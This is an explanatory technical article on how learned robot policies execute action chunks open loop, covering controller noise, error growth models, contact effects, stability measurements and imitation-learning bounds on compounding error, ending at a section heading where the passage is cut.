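# Compounding error and distribution shift when learned robot policies execute action chunks open loop

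## How a learned robot policy plans and executes its actions

A learned robot policy is a program, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into commands for a robot's motors. Many policies for robot arms predict a short sequence of future actions, called an *action chunk*, from one set of camera images. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk before the policy receives another image. Carrying out actions without using new observations is called *open-loop execution*. In a *closed-loop rollout*, the policy receives a new observation at every control step. The difference matters because arms follow commands imperfectly and objects slip. An uncorrected error can bring the robot into situations absent from its training data, where the policy's next actions may be even worse.

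### From demonstrations to motor torque

Most of these policies come from *behaviour cloning*. A person steers the robot through a task, often fifty times or more, while a computer records the camera images, the joint angles and the person's commands. Supervised learning then fits a network to the record. In the simplest version, as Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) write it in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, training picks the policy π that maximises

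$$\sum_{(o_t,\,a_t)\in D}\log \pi(a_t\mid o_t),$$

where $o_t$ is the observation at step t, $a_t$ the demonstrator's action at that step, and D the set of recorded pairs. The sum measures agreement with the demonstrator in the recorded situations. Whether the task succeeds does not enter into it, and neither do situations that the demonstrator never reached.

A *visuomotor policy* is a learned function from camera images and joint readings to robot actions. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained one for a pair of low-cost arms. It took in four colour images and 14 joint readings, seven per arm including the gripper, and output target positions for the same 14 joints at fifty steps a second. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) also takes a written instruction, and engineers build it on a network already trained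 on large amounts of images and text. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA with about five billion parameters. A four-billion-parameter vision-language model processes the images and the instruction, and a much smaller "action expert" generates the motion.

A policy usually commands joint angles or the pose of the *end effector* (the gripper or tool at the end of the arm) rather than forces. Either can be given as an absolute position or a displacement. Displacements inside a chunk also need a reference point (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*). To move a gripper 3 mm to the right in three equal steps, a policy can output 1, 1, 1, with each displacement measured from the previous predicted position, or 1, 2, 3, with each measured from the gripper's position when the chunk began. Software adds each displacement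 to its reference point and, for an end-effector pose, solves for the joint angles that produce it. The low-level controller then receives a target angle for each joint.

That controller turns the target into torque. Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026), in *Tune to Learn*, give the usual law:

$$\tau = K_p(q_d - q) + K_d(\dot q_d - \dot q) + g(q).$$

In this equation, q is the measured joint angles, $q_d$ is the target angles, a dot marks a rate of change, and g(q) is the torque that holds the arm up against gravity. The first term acts like a spring of stiffness $K_p$ that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second acts like a damper that limits overshoot. Suppose a joint has a stiffness of 100 newton-metres per radian and its target is 0.02 radians ahead. When the joint is at rest, the spring term supplies 2 newton-metres. If contact with an object resists with 0.5 newton-metres, the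 joint stops 0.005 radians short of its target, which produces a 3 mm error at a point 0.6 metres from the joint.

The difference between the motion an action commands and the motion the robot makes is *controller noise*. It is often small. In several large public datasets of robot demonstrations, Bronars and colleagues found arms that tracked their commands closely and with little lag. The gap between target and actual position can even be useful. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, operators moved small "leader" arms by hand, and larger "follower" arms copied them. The researchers trained on the leader's positions because the distance between leader and follower determined how hard the follower pressed.

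While the robot executes an open-loop chunk, its controller still uses feedback, but only from joint angles. If a peg slips in the gripper, every joint may be exactly on target while the peg points at the wrong place. Detecting this error requires a camera or another sensor that responds to the object.

### One peg, three ways of executing a chunk

Three numbers describe how a policy uses its chunks. The *prediction horizon* H is the number of actions in a chunk. The *execution horizon* s is the number of those actions that the robot executes before the next query. The *context length* is the number of recent observations the policy receives, which is one or two for a large majority of cloned policies, as Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*. An attempt at a task, or episode, lasts T control steps and so takes about T/s queries. The robot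 runs each chunk to its end when s = H and performs a closed-loop rollout when s = 1. In *receding-horizon execution*, s is between these values, so the robot executes the first s actions of each chunk and the policy then predicts a new chunk from a new observation.

It helps to know what a well-trained chunk contains. In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) work this out for a simple linear case. Let the state $x_t$ of robot and objects change by the rule $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Ba_t + w_t$, where $w_t$ is a random disturbance with mean zero, and let the demonstrator apply the feedback rule $a_t = -Kx_t$. Substituting one into the other gives $x_{t+1} = (A-BK)x_t + w_t$. The disturbances average out to zero, so the best prediction of the action i steps ahead is

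$$a_{t+i} = -K(A-BK)^i x_t.$$

The formula no longer contains the disturbance w, so the chunk doesn't respond to each disturbance as it occurs, as a demonstrator would. The formula still contains the matrices A and B, so the network must implicitly learn how the robot and the objects move as well as what the demonstrator does.

Suppose a peg hangs 8 mm to the side of a hole that tolerates 1 mm of misalignment. The robot takes ten control steps a second, and its policy predicts chunks of H = 16 actions. The demonstrator halves the remaining gap at every step (A = B = 1 and K = ½), and the policy has learned this perfectly. Its first chunk therefore contains sideways moves of 4, 2, 1, 0.5 mm and so on. After the first three moves, the gap is 1 mm. The peg then slips 3 mm in the gripper, away from the hole, which widens the gap to 4 mm.

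If the robot executes the whole chunk open loop, the thirteen remaining moves add up to 1 mm and leave a gap of 3 mm. The next image arrives 1.3 seconds after the slip. If the chunk also lowers the peg, the peg is pressing on the rim by then.

With s = 8, the robot carries out five more moves of the old chunk after the slip. Half a second after the slip, the policy receives a new image, which shows a gap of about 3 mm. The robot does not execute the last eight actions of the old chunk. The new chunk starts with a 1.5 mm move, and after its second move the peg is within tolerance.

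With s = 1, the next image after the slip shows the 4 mm gap, so the next move is 2 mm instead of the 0.5 mm in the old chunk. Two moves after the slip, the gap is 1 mm. The policy still predicts sixteen actions per query, but the robot executes only the first, so sixteen steps require sixteen queries instead of one or two.

More queries can only help in this example, because the policy has the right action for every gap it could meet, which isn't guaranteed for a cloned policy. The example also treats a query as instantaneous, but on a real robot the network takes time to compute. The arm can stand still during that time, which *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls synchronous execution. In asynchronous execution, the arm keeps following the old chunk, so the observation used to compute the new chunk is d steps old by the time that chunk is ready, where d is the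 *inference latency*.

### Where the practice comes from

Policies that output several actions at once existed before 2023, but according to Lazzati and colleagues, the robot typically executed only the first. Two projects published weeks apart in spring 2023 made open-loop execution common. One was Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), by Zhao and colleagues. Their robot arms cost around $5,000 each and were accurate only to 5–8 mm. The tasks included slotting a battery into a remote control and threading a cable tie. Each chunk held 100 actions, or two seconds of motion. After training on about ten minutes of demonstrations per task, ACT slotted the battery in 96% of attempts.

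The arm can jerk when the policy receives a new observation only once per chunk. The full version of ACT therefore uses *temporal ensembling*, which queries the policy at every step and averages all the actions that overlapping chunks predict for the current step. Prediction i, counting from the oldest, has weight exp(−mi). The policy receives every image, but with m = 0 and a hundred overlapping chunks, the prediction from the newest image makes up only a hundredth of the average.

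The other project, Diffusion Policy, trained a network that starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a sequence of actions. For most tasks, the network predicted 16 actions (H = 16) from the two latest observations, and the robot executed 8 of them (s = 8) before the next query. On a real robot that pushed a T-shaped block, the policy issued ten commands a second and the arm executed six between queries, so each open-loop stretch lasted 0.6 seconds.

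In *π0*, from the company Physical Intelligence, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) used chunks in a VLA. They tried temporal ensembling but dropped it because it hurt performance. Lazzati and colleagues write that nearly every large training effort for robot policies since ACT has relied on chunks. Recent examples include a humanoid model, *ω-0* (2026), and a version of Physical Intelligence's later π0.5 in *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026). In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) attached an action network to a vision-language model with 552 billion parameters. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, they used the same two horizons as Diffusion Policy had three years earlier.

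| Policy | Source | H | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, without ensembling | Zhao and colleagues | 100 | 100 |
| Diffusion Policy, most tasks | Chi and colleagues | 16 | 8 |
| π0 | Black and colleagues | 50 | 16 or 25, depending on the robot |
| π0.5, adapted | *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* | 10 | 5 |
| ω-0 | *ω-0* | 25 | 8 |
| ScaleVLA on LIBERO | Yu and colleagues | 16 | 8 |

### The reasons its inventors gave

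Zhao and colleagues argued that a policy has fewer chances to drift from the demonstrations when it makes fewer decisions. Their demonstrations lasted 400 to 700 steps, so a policy that commits to 100 actions at a time makes four to seven decisions instead of several hundred.

Predicting action chunks can also help a policy handle pauses in demonstrations. If an operator holds the arm still for a second, the images at the start and end of the pause look alike. A policy that maps one image to one action cannot determine from the image when to move again, so the robot may stay still indefinitely. The operator is a *non-Markovian demonstrator*, one whose next action depends on more than the current observation, here on how long the pause has lasted. A chunk can include both the rest of the pause and the motion that ends it. Chi and colleagues encountered the same problem in a cooking task, where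 a ladle has to rest in thick tomato sauce until it fills.

Chunking was also meant to make motion smooth and consistent. Some demonstrations go round the T-shaped block on the left and others on the right. If the policy samples each action separately, it may switch between these routes from one action to the next, making the arm jitter. Sampling a whole chunk at once keeps the robot on one route for the length of the chunk. Chi and colleagues also argued that chunks help with delay, because a robot with a stock of planned actions can keep moving during image processing, network computation and data transfer.

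### Why more feedback is not obviously better

The observations a policy receives when it runs differ from those in its training data, a difference called *distribution shift*. Skilled demonstrators seldom make mistakes, so Black and colleagues warn that training a policy only on high-quality demonstrations does not teach it to recover from them. In a task where two arms had to unroll a dog mat, Chi and colleagues saw a policy struggle to correct itself after a missed grasp, and the robot got stuck repeating the same behaviour.

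*Compounding error* is error that grows over an episode because each error leads to states where further errors are larger or more likely. Zhao and colleagues give the example of threading a cable tie, where an error of a few millimetres in the first grasp could grow to more than ten millimetres by the insertion. Their policy, ACT, lifted the tie in 92% of attempts, passed it to the other gripper in 40% and threaded it in 20%.

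Control engineers usually handle error with feedback, measuring often and correcting early. Zeng and colleagues observe that the best robot policies replan as fast as they can in reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and reward, and in model predictive control, where a planner uses a model of the dynamics. Cloned policies often don't follow this pattern. ACT's average success in simulation rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100 executed in full, though that comparison changed H and s together. For Diffusion Policy, Chi and colleagues found that eight actions per query worked best on most tasks, but they chose s = 1 for a simulated block-pushing task. The demonstrations for that task came from a scripted program that based each action only on the current state.

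## How a small controller error grows while a chunk plays out

How long a robot can safely act open loop depends on what happens to an error before the next camera image arrives. Suppose a policy predicts eight actions that lower an open gripper over a small cube, close the fingers and lift. At the second step, friction in a joint leaves the gripper 2 mm to the left of its target. The policy computed the remaining six actions from an image taken before the miss, so they don't correct for it. The controller may recover most of the 2 mm at the third step, because its joint sensors measure the error. But if a finger has already caught the edge of the cube and tilted it, bringing the arm back on target does not straighten the cube. At the sixth step the fingers close as planned and grip the cube by a corner. The policy then has to predict its next chunk from an image of a crooked cube in a closed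 gripper, which appears in none of the demonstrations.

*VLA-GAUGE* (2026), a benchmark for VLAs, cites this chain of effects as its reason for testing policies on a moving simulated robot. A test on stored images measures only the first wrong action, not its effect on later images.

### Sources of controller noise

One source is tracking lag. The control law in the previous section includes a target speed, but many policies supply only target positions, and the damping term then resists all motion, including the intended motion. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *APEX*, write the motion of a single joint under such a controller as

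$$J\ddot q = K_p(q_d - q) - K_d\dot q + d,$$

where J is the joint's inertia and d collects friction and other forces that the model leaves out. At constant speed the left side is zero. Without friction, the joint then trails its target by $K_d/K_p$ times its speed. If that ratio is 0.05 seconds and the joint turns at 0.5 radians per second, the lag is 0.025 radians, which puts a point 0.6 metres from the joint 15 mm behind.

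The same researchers measured how much a poorly matched controller hurts performance by itself. They replayed expert demonstrations in simulation, without the policy, through a controller whose settings did not match the arm. The joints missed their targets by 25 to 35 thousandths of a radian, and only 62.5% of the replays across four tasks succeeded. The researchers then added a layer that adjusts each command according to the measured tracking error. The average miss fell from 30.8 to 18.2 thousandths of a radian and success rose to 81.3%, without any new camera images. A better controller can therefore fix some failures that seem to call for faster replanning.

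The gap between commanded and achieved gripper poses widens when an object blocks the arm. *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a gap of about 33 mm when contact stalled the arm. A learned correction for delay and weakened motion reduced the error to 2.4 mm, so nearly all of it was predictable. A predictable gap does little harm if it was also present during the demonstrations, because the operator's commands already allow for it, but it becomes an error when the controller, speed or load changes.

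Saturation is the failure to follow a command that exceeds a limit. The controller in *Multi-Resolution Tactile Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Manipulation* (2026) accepts a target pose 15 times a second and limits each step to 75 mm of travel, so a target 90 mm away leaves the arm at least 15 mm short. Joint-speed limits have the same effect. In *FeasibleCap* (2026), an arm successfully replayed eight of ten human pick-and-place demonstrations but only two of ten tosses, because the tossing motions were often too fast for its joints. When the system warned demonstrators during recording that the arm could not keep up, the arm successfully replayed all ten pick-and-place demonstrations and six of ten tosses.

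The controller can't correct calibration errors because the joint sensors don't detect them. If the zero point of a joint's angle sensor is off by 0.005 radians, a gripper 0.6 metres from the joint is 3 mm out of place even when the sensor reads exactly the commanded angle. The joint sensors also can't detect slip, as in the peg example. *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (2025) describes a system that retrieves a demonstrated trajectory and replays it open loop. In the paper's failure analysis, 20.2% of failures came from tasks with a held object, where the grasp differed from the one in the demonstration and the replay carried that difference through to the end.

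### Absolute positions and displacements

Whether small controller errors add up depends on whether the commands are absolute targets or displacements. Suppose an arm should advance 1 mm per step and its controller covers 90% of the distance to its target each time. With absolute targets of 1, 2 and 3 mm, the arm reaches 0.9, 1.89 and 2.89 mm. The shortfall levels off at about 0.11 mm because each new target includes the distance the arm failed to cover before. If each command instead adds 1 mm to the arm's measured position, the arm reaches 0.9, 1.8 and 2.7 mm. Later commands don't correct the shortfall, so it grows by 0.1 mm per step and reaches 1.6 mm after 16 steps.

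Software can also add each displacement to the previous target. The targets are then 1, 2 and 3 mm again, and the shortfall stays at 0.11 mm. Bronars and colleagues treated the starting point as a setting and let the people who steered their robot pick the one that suited each controller.

Adding each displacement to the previous target protects against controller noise but not against prediction errors. If every displacement in a chunk is 0.1 mm too long, the sixteenth target is 1.6 mm off. Feng and colleagues proved that when each displacement starts from the previous predicted position, the worst-case error over a chunk grows in proportion to its length. For sixteen actions, the bound is about ten times the prediction error. Absolute positions, or displacements measured from the gripper's pose at the start of the chunk, do not amplify the prediction error. On a real arm, displacements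 measured from that starting pose scored about 10% better on average than step-by-step ones.

Displacements are still measured from a sensed starting pose, however, so if the arm ends one chunk 2 mm off, all targets in the next chunk shift by 2 mm unless the policy allows for it. Feng and colleagues trained policies on 60-action chunks, or two seconds of motion, and tried execution horizons from 15 to 60. Absolute positions did best with long horizons and displacements with shorter ones. This may be because of that shift between chunks. The main experiments therefore used s = 60 for absolute positions and s = 30 for displacements. Displacements still performed better. For joint commands from a flow-matching policy, a relative of Diffusion Policy, they scored 88.0 overall, against 79.6 for absolute positions. Feng and colleagues attribute this to easier learning, since the network has to predict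 only a nearby movement and not a place in the whole workspace.

### The spread after n steps

A one-line model shows how fast errors can build up. Let $e_j$ be the distance between where the robot is at step j and where it should be. During each step the existing error changes by a factor a, and new noise $w_j$ with mean zero and standard deviation σ comes in:

$$e_{j+1} = a\,e_j + w_j.$$

Starting from no error, the first two steps give $e_1 = w_0$ and $e_2 = a w_0 + w_1$. After n steps,

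$$e_n = w_{n-1} + a\,w_{n-2} + a^2 w_{n-3} + \dots + a^{n-1} w_0.$$

If the noise at one step is independent of the noise at every other, the variances add, and the variance of $e_n$ is $\sigma^2(1 + a^2 + a^4 + \dots + a^{2(n-1)})$. Summing this geometric series and taking the square root gives the typical error, or spread:

$$\text{spread}_n = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{a^{2n}-1}{a^2-1}}, \qquad \text{or } \sigma\sqrt{n} \text{ when } a = 1.$$

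The table shows the spread for noise of σ = 1 mm per step.

| Steps without correction | a = 0.8 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 mm | 1.0 mm | 1.0 mm |
| 8 | 1.6 mm | 2.8 mm | 4.1 mm |
| 16 | 1.7 mm | 4.0 mm | 9.8 mm |
| 24 | 1.7 mm | 4.9 mm | 21.4 mm |

When a = 0.8, old errors fade about as fast as new ones arrive, so a chunk of any length ends with nearly the same spread. When a = 1, each error stays the same size, and errors from successive steps accumulate. When a = 1.1, doubling the open-loop stretch from 8 to 16 steps more than doubles the spread.

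The formula underestimates the accumulated error when the error has the same sign at every step, as with lag, because such errors don't partly cancel as random ones do. A constant shortfall of 1 mm per step adds up to 4.9 mm after 16 steps for a = 0.8, 16 mm for a = 1 and 36 mm for a = 1.1.

In *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, Seo (2026) derives the same sum for an arm with several joints, with a matrix in place of a. Here the noise is the policy's prediction error, and the controller determines how much of it reaches the arm. For a single joint with continuous random noise, the variance of the position settles at $\sigma^2 K_p/(2K_d)$, so halving the stiffness halves the variance. This fits experiments by Bronars and colleagues, in which cloned policies succeeded most often with soft, strongly damped controllers, even though the networks fitted the recorded commands less well in that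 setting. A stiff controller reduces tracking error, but it also passes more of the policy's error on to the arm. Seo's analysis assumes that errors are independent over time and that the arm has nearly linear dynamics around its intended path, and it fits least well where contact begins.

### What contact does to an error

In a real task, the factor a changes from step to step, and the error over a stretch of motion is scaled by the product of these factors. An arm that follows absolute targets in free space usually has a factor below 1, because each new target pulls it back toward the planned path. Contact can raise or lower the factor sharply within one step.

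*Saltation Matrices* (Kong, Payne and colleagues, 2023) explains the mathematics of the moment of impact. Its basic example is a cloud of balls that fall on a slope and slide along it without bouncing. Before the impact the balls are spread out in two directions. Afterwards they all lie on the surface, so they are spread out only along it. Engineers use this effect deliberately when they plan for a robot to push an object against a wall to find out where the object is.

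Contact also turns differences in position into differences in timing. Suppose a gripper moves down at 50 mm per second and sideways at 100 mm per second until friction stops it on the table. If it starts 1 mm higher, it touches the table 0.02 seconds later and travels another 2 mm sideways in that time. The 1 mm vertical error has become a 2 mm horizontal error. A calculation that includes only the change of speed at impact misses this effect, so Kong and colleagues add a term for the difference in arrival time.

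*Robust Physics-Based Manipulation by Interleaving Open and Closed-Loop Execution* (Agboh and Dogar, 2021) tests whether a planned motion shrinks or amplifies small errors. The robot had to reach a target object on a crowded shelf. The planner simulated each motion from several slightly different starting positions and divided the average distance between the runs at the end by the average distance at the start. A ratio below 1 meant that the motion drew the errors together. The planner repeated the test with different guesses about mass, friction and object size and kept the worst result. Free motion usually passed, and pushing through several objects usually failed. A final motion that funnelled the target into the gripper also passed, despite the contact. The robot executed a stretch of motion open loop if it passed the test and replanned at every step if it failed. On 20 real scenes,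 about 38% of the actions ran open loop. The robot succeeded up to 35% more often than with purely open-loop plans, and about as often as with constant replanning but in 40% less execution time.

When a demonstration is replayed in a simulator, a small difference in contact can change the outcome. *DexArena* (2026), a benchmark for robot hands, tests demonstrations by restoring the recorded starting state, replaying the same actions in the same simulator and checking whether the task succeeds. The physics is deterministic, and the simulator can restore everything except its internal record of which surfaces were touching and how hard. During motion with a lot of contact, this small difference can grow, whereas a human operator would have corrected it along the way. The benchmark therefore includes only demonstrations whose replay succeeded. These replays run for whole episodes, often well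 over a hundred steps, which is much longer than the chunks most policies execute.

Similarly, when *R2S-Eval* (2026) feeds actions recorded on a real robot to a simulator, slight errors in the estimated object poses can shift the moment of contact and turn a success into a failure. It therefore allows up to eight attempts, with the objects moved by up to a centimetre and rotated, until one replay works.

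### Replanning changes the factor

So far a has described the robot and the objects while the policy is out of the loop. With a query at every step, the policy can respond to the error. Let its response be a correction of k times the error, in the opposite direction:

$$e_{j+1} = a\,e_j - k\,e_j + w_j = (a-k)\,e_j + w_j.$$

The previous formula still holds with the combined factor a − k in place of a. Take a robot with a = 1. A policy that halves every error, as in the peg example, has k = 0.5 and a combined factor of 0.5, which holds the spread after 16 steps to about 1.2 mm. A policy that does not respond to the error has k = 0 and ends with the same 4 mm spread as an open-loop robot. If the policy moves slightly the wrong way, with k = −0.1, the factor is 1.1 and the spread reaches 9.8 mm. The error also grows if the policy corrects too strongly. With k = 2.1, the factor is −1.1, and the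 error changes sides at every step as it grows.

Replanning therefore shrinks an error only if the combined factor lies between −1 and 1. Whether it beats open-loop execution depends on how the combined factor compares with a. If a = 0.8 and the policy raises the factor to 1.1, the robot does better to finish the chunk. It does better to replan if a = 1.1 and the policy lowers the factor to 0.8.

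A demonstrator watching the scene supplies a suitable k without thinking about it. A cloned policy has to infer k from demonstrations that contain few errors, and it can respond poorly to an unfamiliar image. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests in which VLAs' success rate fell from over 90% to below 30% when the testers changed the camera's viewpoint. But a new viewpoint alters the whole image, while a gripper 2 mm out of place alters very little of it, so policies' responses to such small errors need to be measured separately.

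### Measuring the factors state by state

The mathematical guarantees for long chunks assume that the robot and objects shrink every error at one fixed rate, a form of incremental stability. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested this assumption on twelve simulated tasks, both with and without replanning. The four tasks from robomimic are lifting a cube, moving a can, fitting a square nut and hanging up a tool. Another four come from MimicGen, including making coffee and stacking, and the last four are RoboCasa kitchen tasks, such as opening a drawer.

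The open-loop test starts from one moment in an episode. The simulator plays the next actions as recorded, then returns to the starting moment and plays them again with a random shift in the first action. The shift is about as large as the trained policy's usual prediction error, and all later actions stay the same. Goyal ran eight shifted versions per moment and measured how far each one drifted from the unshifted run. In the one-line model, the distance after j steps is proportional to $a^j$, so its logarithm rises or falls along a straight line. Goyal fitted such a line,

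$$\log(\text{distance after } j \text{ steps}) \approx \alpha + \lambda j,$$

in which $e^\lambda$ plays the part of a.

The closed-loop test begins with the same kind of shift, but the policy then replans at every step. Many of these policies generate actions from random numbers, so Goyal gave the shifted and unshifted runs the same random numbers to keep them from drifting apart by chance. Ten of the twelve tasks had a policy for this test. The six from robomimic and MimicGen each had their own diffusion policy, and the four kitchen tasks shared GR00T N1.5, a general-purpose VLA from Nvidia.

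Each moment then received one of three labels. It was *unstable* if the fitted line implied that the distance at least doubled over the measured window, and *stable* if the line implied that the distance fell by at least half. Both labels also required the eight runs to agree well enough to rule out chance. All other moments were *unresolved* (Goyal's word is "deadband").

Over 24 open-loop steps from demonstration states, stable moments made up only 0% to 5.5% of the total, depending on the task. Unstable moments made up 15% to 31% in robomimic, 18% to 30% in MimicGen and 3% to 7% in the kitchen tasks. Within robomimic, the typical growth rate was lowest for moving a can and highest for hanging up a tool, the task that demands the most precision. Growth rates were similar from states the policies had reached themselves, so there is no sign that the policies had moved into states where errors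 grow faster.

Most moments were unresolved, usually because the rate was small rather than because the runs disagreed. When the simulated arm lifted a cube, the error was multiplied by between about 0.97 and 1.03 per step in 78% of the moments, which is close to the a = 1 column of the table above. A single error is harmless at this rate, but errors from successive steps would still accumulate.

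### Why the window matters

The share of unstable moments depends heavily on how long the measurement lasts. Goyal refitted the same runs using only their first eight steps.

| Demonstration states | Unstable over 24 steps | Unstable over 8 steps | Stable over 24 steps | Stable over 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube (robomimic) | 21.1% | 69.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Hang up a tool (robomimic) | 31.3% | 65.6% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
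| Make coffee (MimicGen) | 18.4% | 42.0% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| Open a cabinet (RoboCasa) | 3.2% | 74.4% | 1.2% | 2.3% |

The two runs typically separate quickly during the first few steps and then stay a nearly constant distance apart. Suppose the distance grows by a factor of 2.2 in eight steps and then stops growing. The fitted rate over those eight steps is 0.099, above the threshold of 0.087 for a doubling in eight steps, so the moment is labeled unstable. A line fitted to all 24 steps includes the flat part, so its slope is only about 0.025, below the 24-step threshold of 0.029. The same moment is then labeled unresolved, even though the error is still more than twice its initial size.

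Goyal attributes the flat part to the task's geometry, which limits how far two runs of the same actions can separate. Controller lag may explain some of the early rise, because an arm needs several steps to carry out a changed command, so the two runs would separate at first even if nothing amplified the error. If so, the eight-step figures overstate how unstable the physics is.

The early rise still matters when choosing an execution horizon. An eight-step chunk can end while an error is growing at close to its fastest rate, and if the policy's next chunk brings a new error, the rise begins again. With a longer chunk, the rise happens once and is spread over more steps. Goyal suggests this as a possible advantage of longer chunks, but the experiment could not confirm it because each run contained only one error.

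### Why replanning seldom shrank the error

With replanning at every step, Goyal still found only 3 to 88 moments of clear contraction per task, against hundreds of other moments. A shorter execution horizon would plainly help where an error grew open loop but shrank when the policy could respond, but the share of such cases was close to zero in all three collections. Moments that were unstable open loop mostly became unresolved with replanning or stayed unstable. In terms of the model, the policy's corrections often brought a factor above 1 down towards 1 but rarely clearly below it.

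Goyal traces this to the training data, which covers few states beyond those the demonstrator visited. The diffusion policies were trained without deliberately disturbed demonstrations or examples of recovery. The demonstrator and the robot together form a stable system because a person sees an error and corrects it, but the same robot is not necessarily stable under the learned policy.

The diffusion policies predicted chunks of eight actions, so Goyal could measure their open-loop growth over only eight steps, while the closed-loop measurement covered 24. Lengthening the window is enough to move many moments from unstable to unresolved, so some of the apparent benefit of replanning on six of the ten tasks may come from the longer window. The kitchen tasks used 24 steps for both measurements. The finding that few moments were stable is more reliable, because the share of stable moments hardly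 changed with the window length.

Goyal also tested whether a robot could predict unstable moments from its camera images and joint readings alone. For open-loop execution, a network given one unstable and one stable moment picked out the unstable one 63% to 94% of the time, depending on the task. It was much worse at predicting how fast an error would grow. Its predictions for the closed-loop case were also less reliable, partly because there were few stable examples to learn from.

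The study used only simulation and applied one shift at a time, changing the gripper's commanded position but never its rotation. It also does not establish which way of executing a chunk completes more tasks. It measured the distance between two runs, and a robot can succeed without closing that distance. A gripper that comes down 3 mm to one side may still lift the cube, and a policy that replans may take a different route to the same goal. Conversely, a 2 mm gap between runs may be harmless in one task but cause a failure in another that involves a hole with 1 mm of clearance.

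## How errors compound when the policy decides at every step

Goyal's test followed a single error for 24 steps. An episode lasts hundreds of steps, and a policy that chooses a new action at every step can make a new error each time. If the policy picks from a few discrete actions, a small error rate in training can lead to a total loss that grows at worst with the square of the episode length T. For continuous actions, which robot arms use, the loss can grow exponentially with T. The policies in this section predict one action per query (H = s = 1) unless otherwise stated.

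### The quadratic bound

The squared growth result comes from *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010). Suppose each step has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 whenever the robot is off its task. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the policy disagrees with the demonstrator in a state that the demonstrator reaches at step $t$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over the episode. Testing the policy on held-out demonstrations gives an estimate of $\varepsilon$.

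Now let the policy and the demonstrator start from the same position and meet the same random disturbances. They pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the probability that the first disagreement comes at step t is at most $\varepsilon_t$. From then on the policy may be in states that no demonstration contains, and the analysis assumes the worst, a cost of 1 at each of the T − t + 1 steps that are left. Summing over the possible times of the first disagreement gives

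$$\text{extra cost}\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\;=\;\varepsilon T^2.$$

For ε = 0.001 and T = 300, the bound is 90. The middle expression gives 45 if the risk is the same at every step, and reaches 90 only if all the errors come at the start. A policy that takes a wrong first action in 30% of episodes and agrees with the demonstrator in every later demonstrated state still has an average error rate of 0.001. If it can never recover from that first mistake, it loses all 300 steps in 30% of episodes, an average of 90 lost steps per episode. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point to such examples as proof that the bound can't be improved in general.

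They also cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a predictor is trained with the correct previous output as its input but must use its own previous output when it runs. Their formula for the expected number of mistakes matches a process in which the predictor copies its last output but accidentally flips it with probability ε, so one flip makes every later output wrong until the next flip. With the same ε and T, the formula gives about 37 expected mistakes in 300 steps, compared with 0.3 if every input were correct.

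*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in self-driving cars. A driver who is braking now was almost always braking a moment ago, so a policy that receives the previous action as input can score very well on recorded data by repeating it. On the road, if that policy brakes once by mistake, it keeps braking.

In the 300-step example, the cost can't exceed 300, but with ε = 0.01 the bound is 900. Every policy satisfies that bound, so it gives no information about whether the robot will fail. The quadratic bound is informative only while εT is below 1, so at an error rate of 0.001 it is uninformative for episodes longer than a thousand steps.

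The bound also depends on how cost is counted. If a failed episode has a total cost of 1, however early it went wrong, a value of 90 is again impossible. The right bound is then the probability of at least one disagreement, which is at most εT = 0.3.

### What recovery is worth

The demonstrator could often recover from a mistake, which the worst case assumes is impossible. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. In the earlier peg example, a wrong move that leaves the peg 4 mm off adds two steps outside the 1 mm tolerance, because the demonstrator halves the gap at each step. If no wrong move adds more than that, u = 2.

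Ross and his co-authors compare runs in which the policy acts for the first t steps and the demonstrator finishes the episode. Moving the handover one step later changes only who chooses the action at step t, so it adds at most u times the probability of a disagreement there. Moving it from the first step to the last, one step at a time, turns the demonstrator's run into the policy's run. The total is

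$$\text{extra cost}\;\le\;u\,\varepsilon' T.$$

With ε′ = 0.001, T = 300 and u = 1, the bound is 0.3 instead of 90. For the peg, it is 0.6. If a mistake cannot be corrected, u can be as large as T, and the bound is 90 again.

Here ε′ is the policy's error rate in states that the policy itself reaches, whereas ε is its error rate in states that the demonstrator reaches. A policy with an error rate of 0.001 on held-out demonstrations may do far worse after its first mistake, so validation error shouldn't be used as ε′ in the linear bound. DAgger, which Ross and his co-authors proposed in the same paper, lowers ε′ by having the demonstrator label states that the policy has reached.

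Spencer and colleagues connect the two error rates by assuming that the policy visits no state more than C times as often as the demonstrator does. The extra cost is then at most the smaller of CuεT and εT², with ε measured on demonstrations. With C = 10 and u = 1, the 300-step example gives 3. But if the policy reaches a state that the demonstrator never visits, such as the crooked cube in a closed gripper, C is infinite and only the quadratic bound applies. The demonstrator's ability to straighten the cube easily doesn't help if no demonstration shows it.

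### Counting episodes instead of steps

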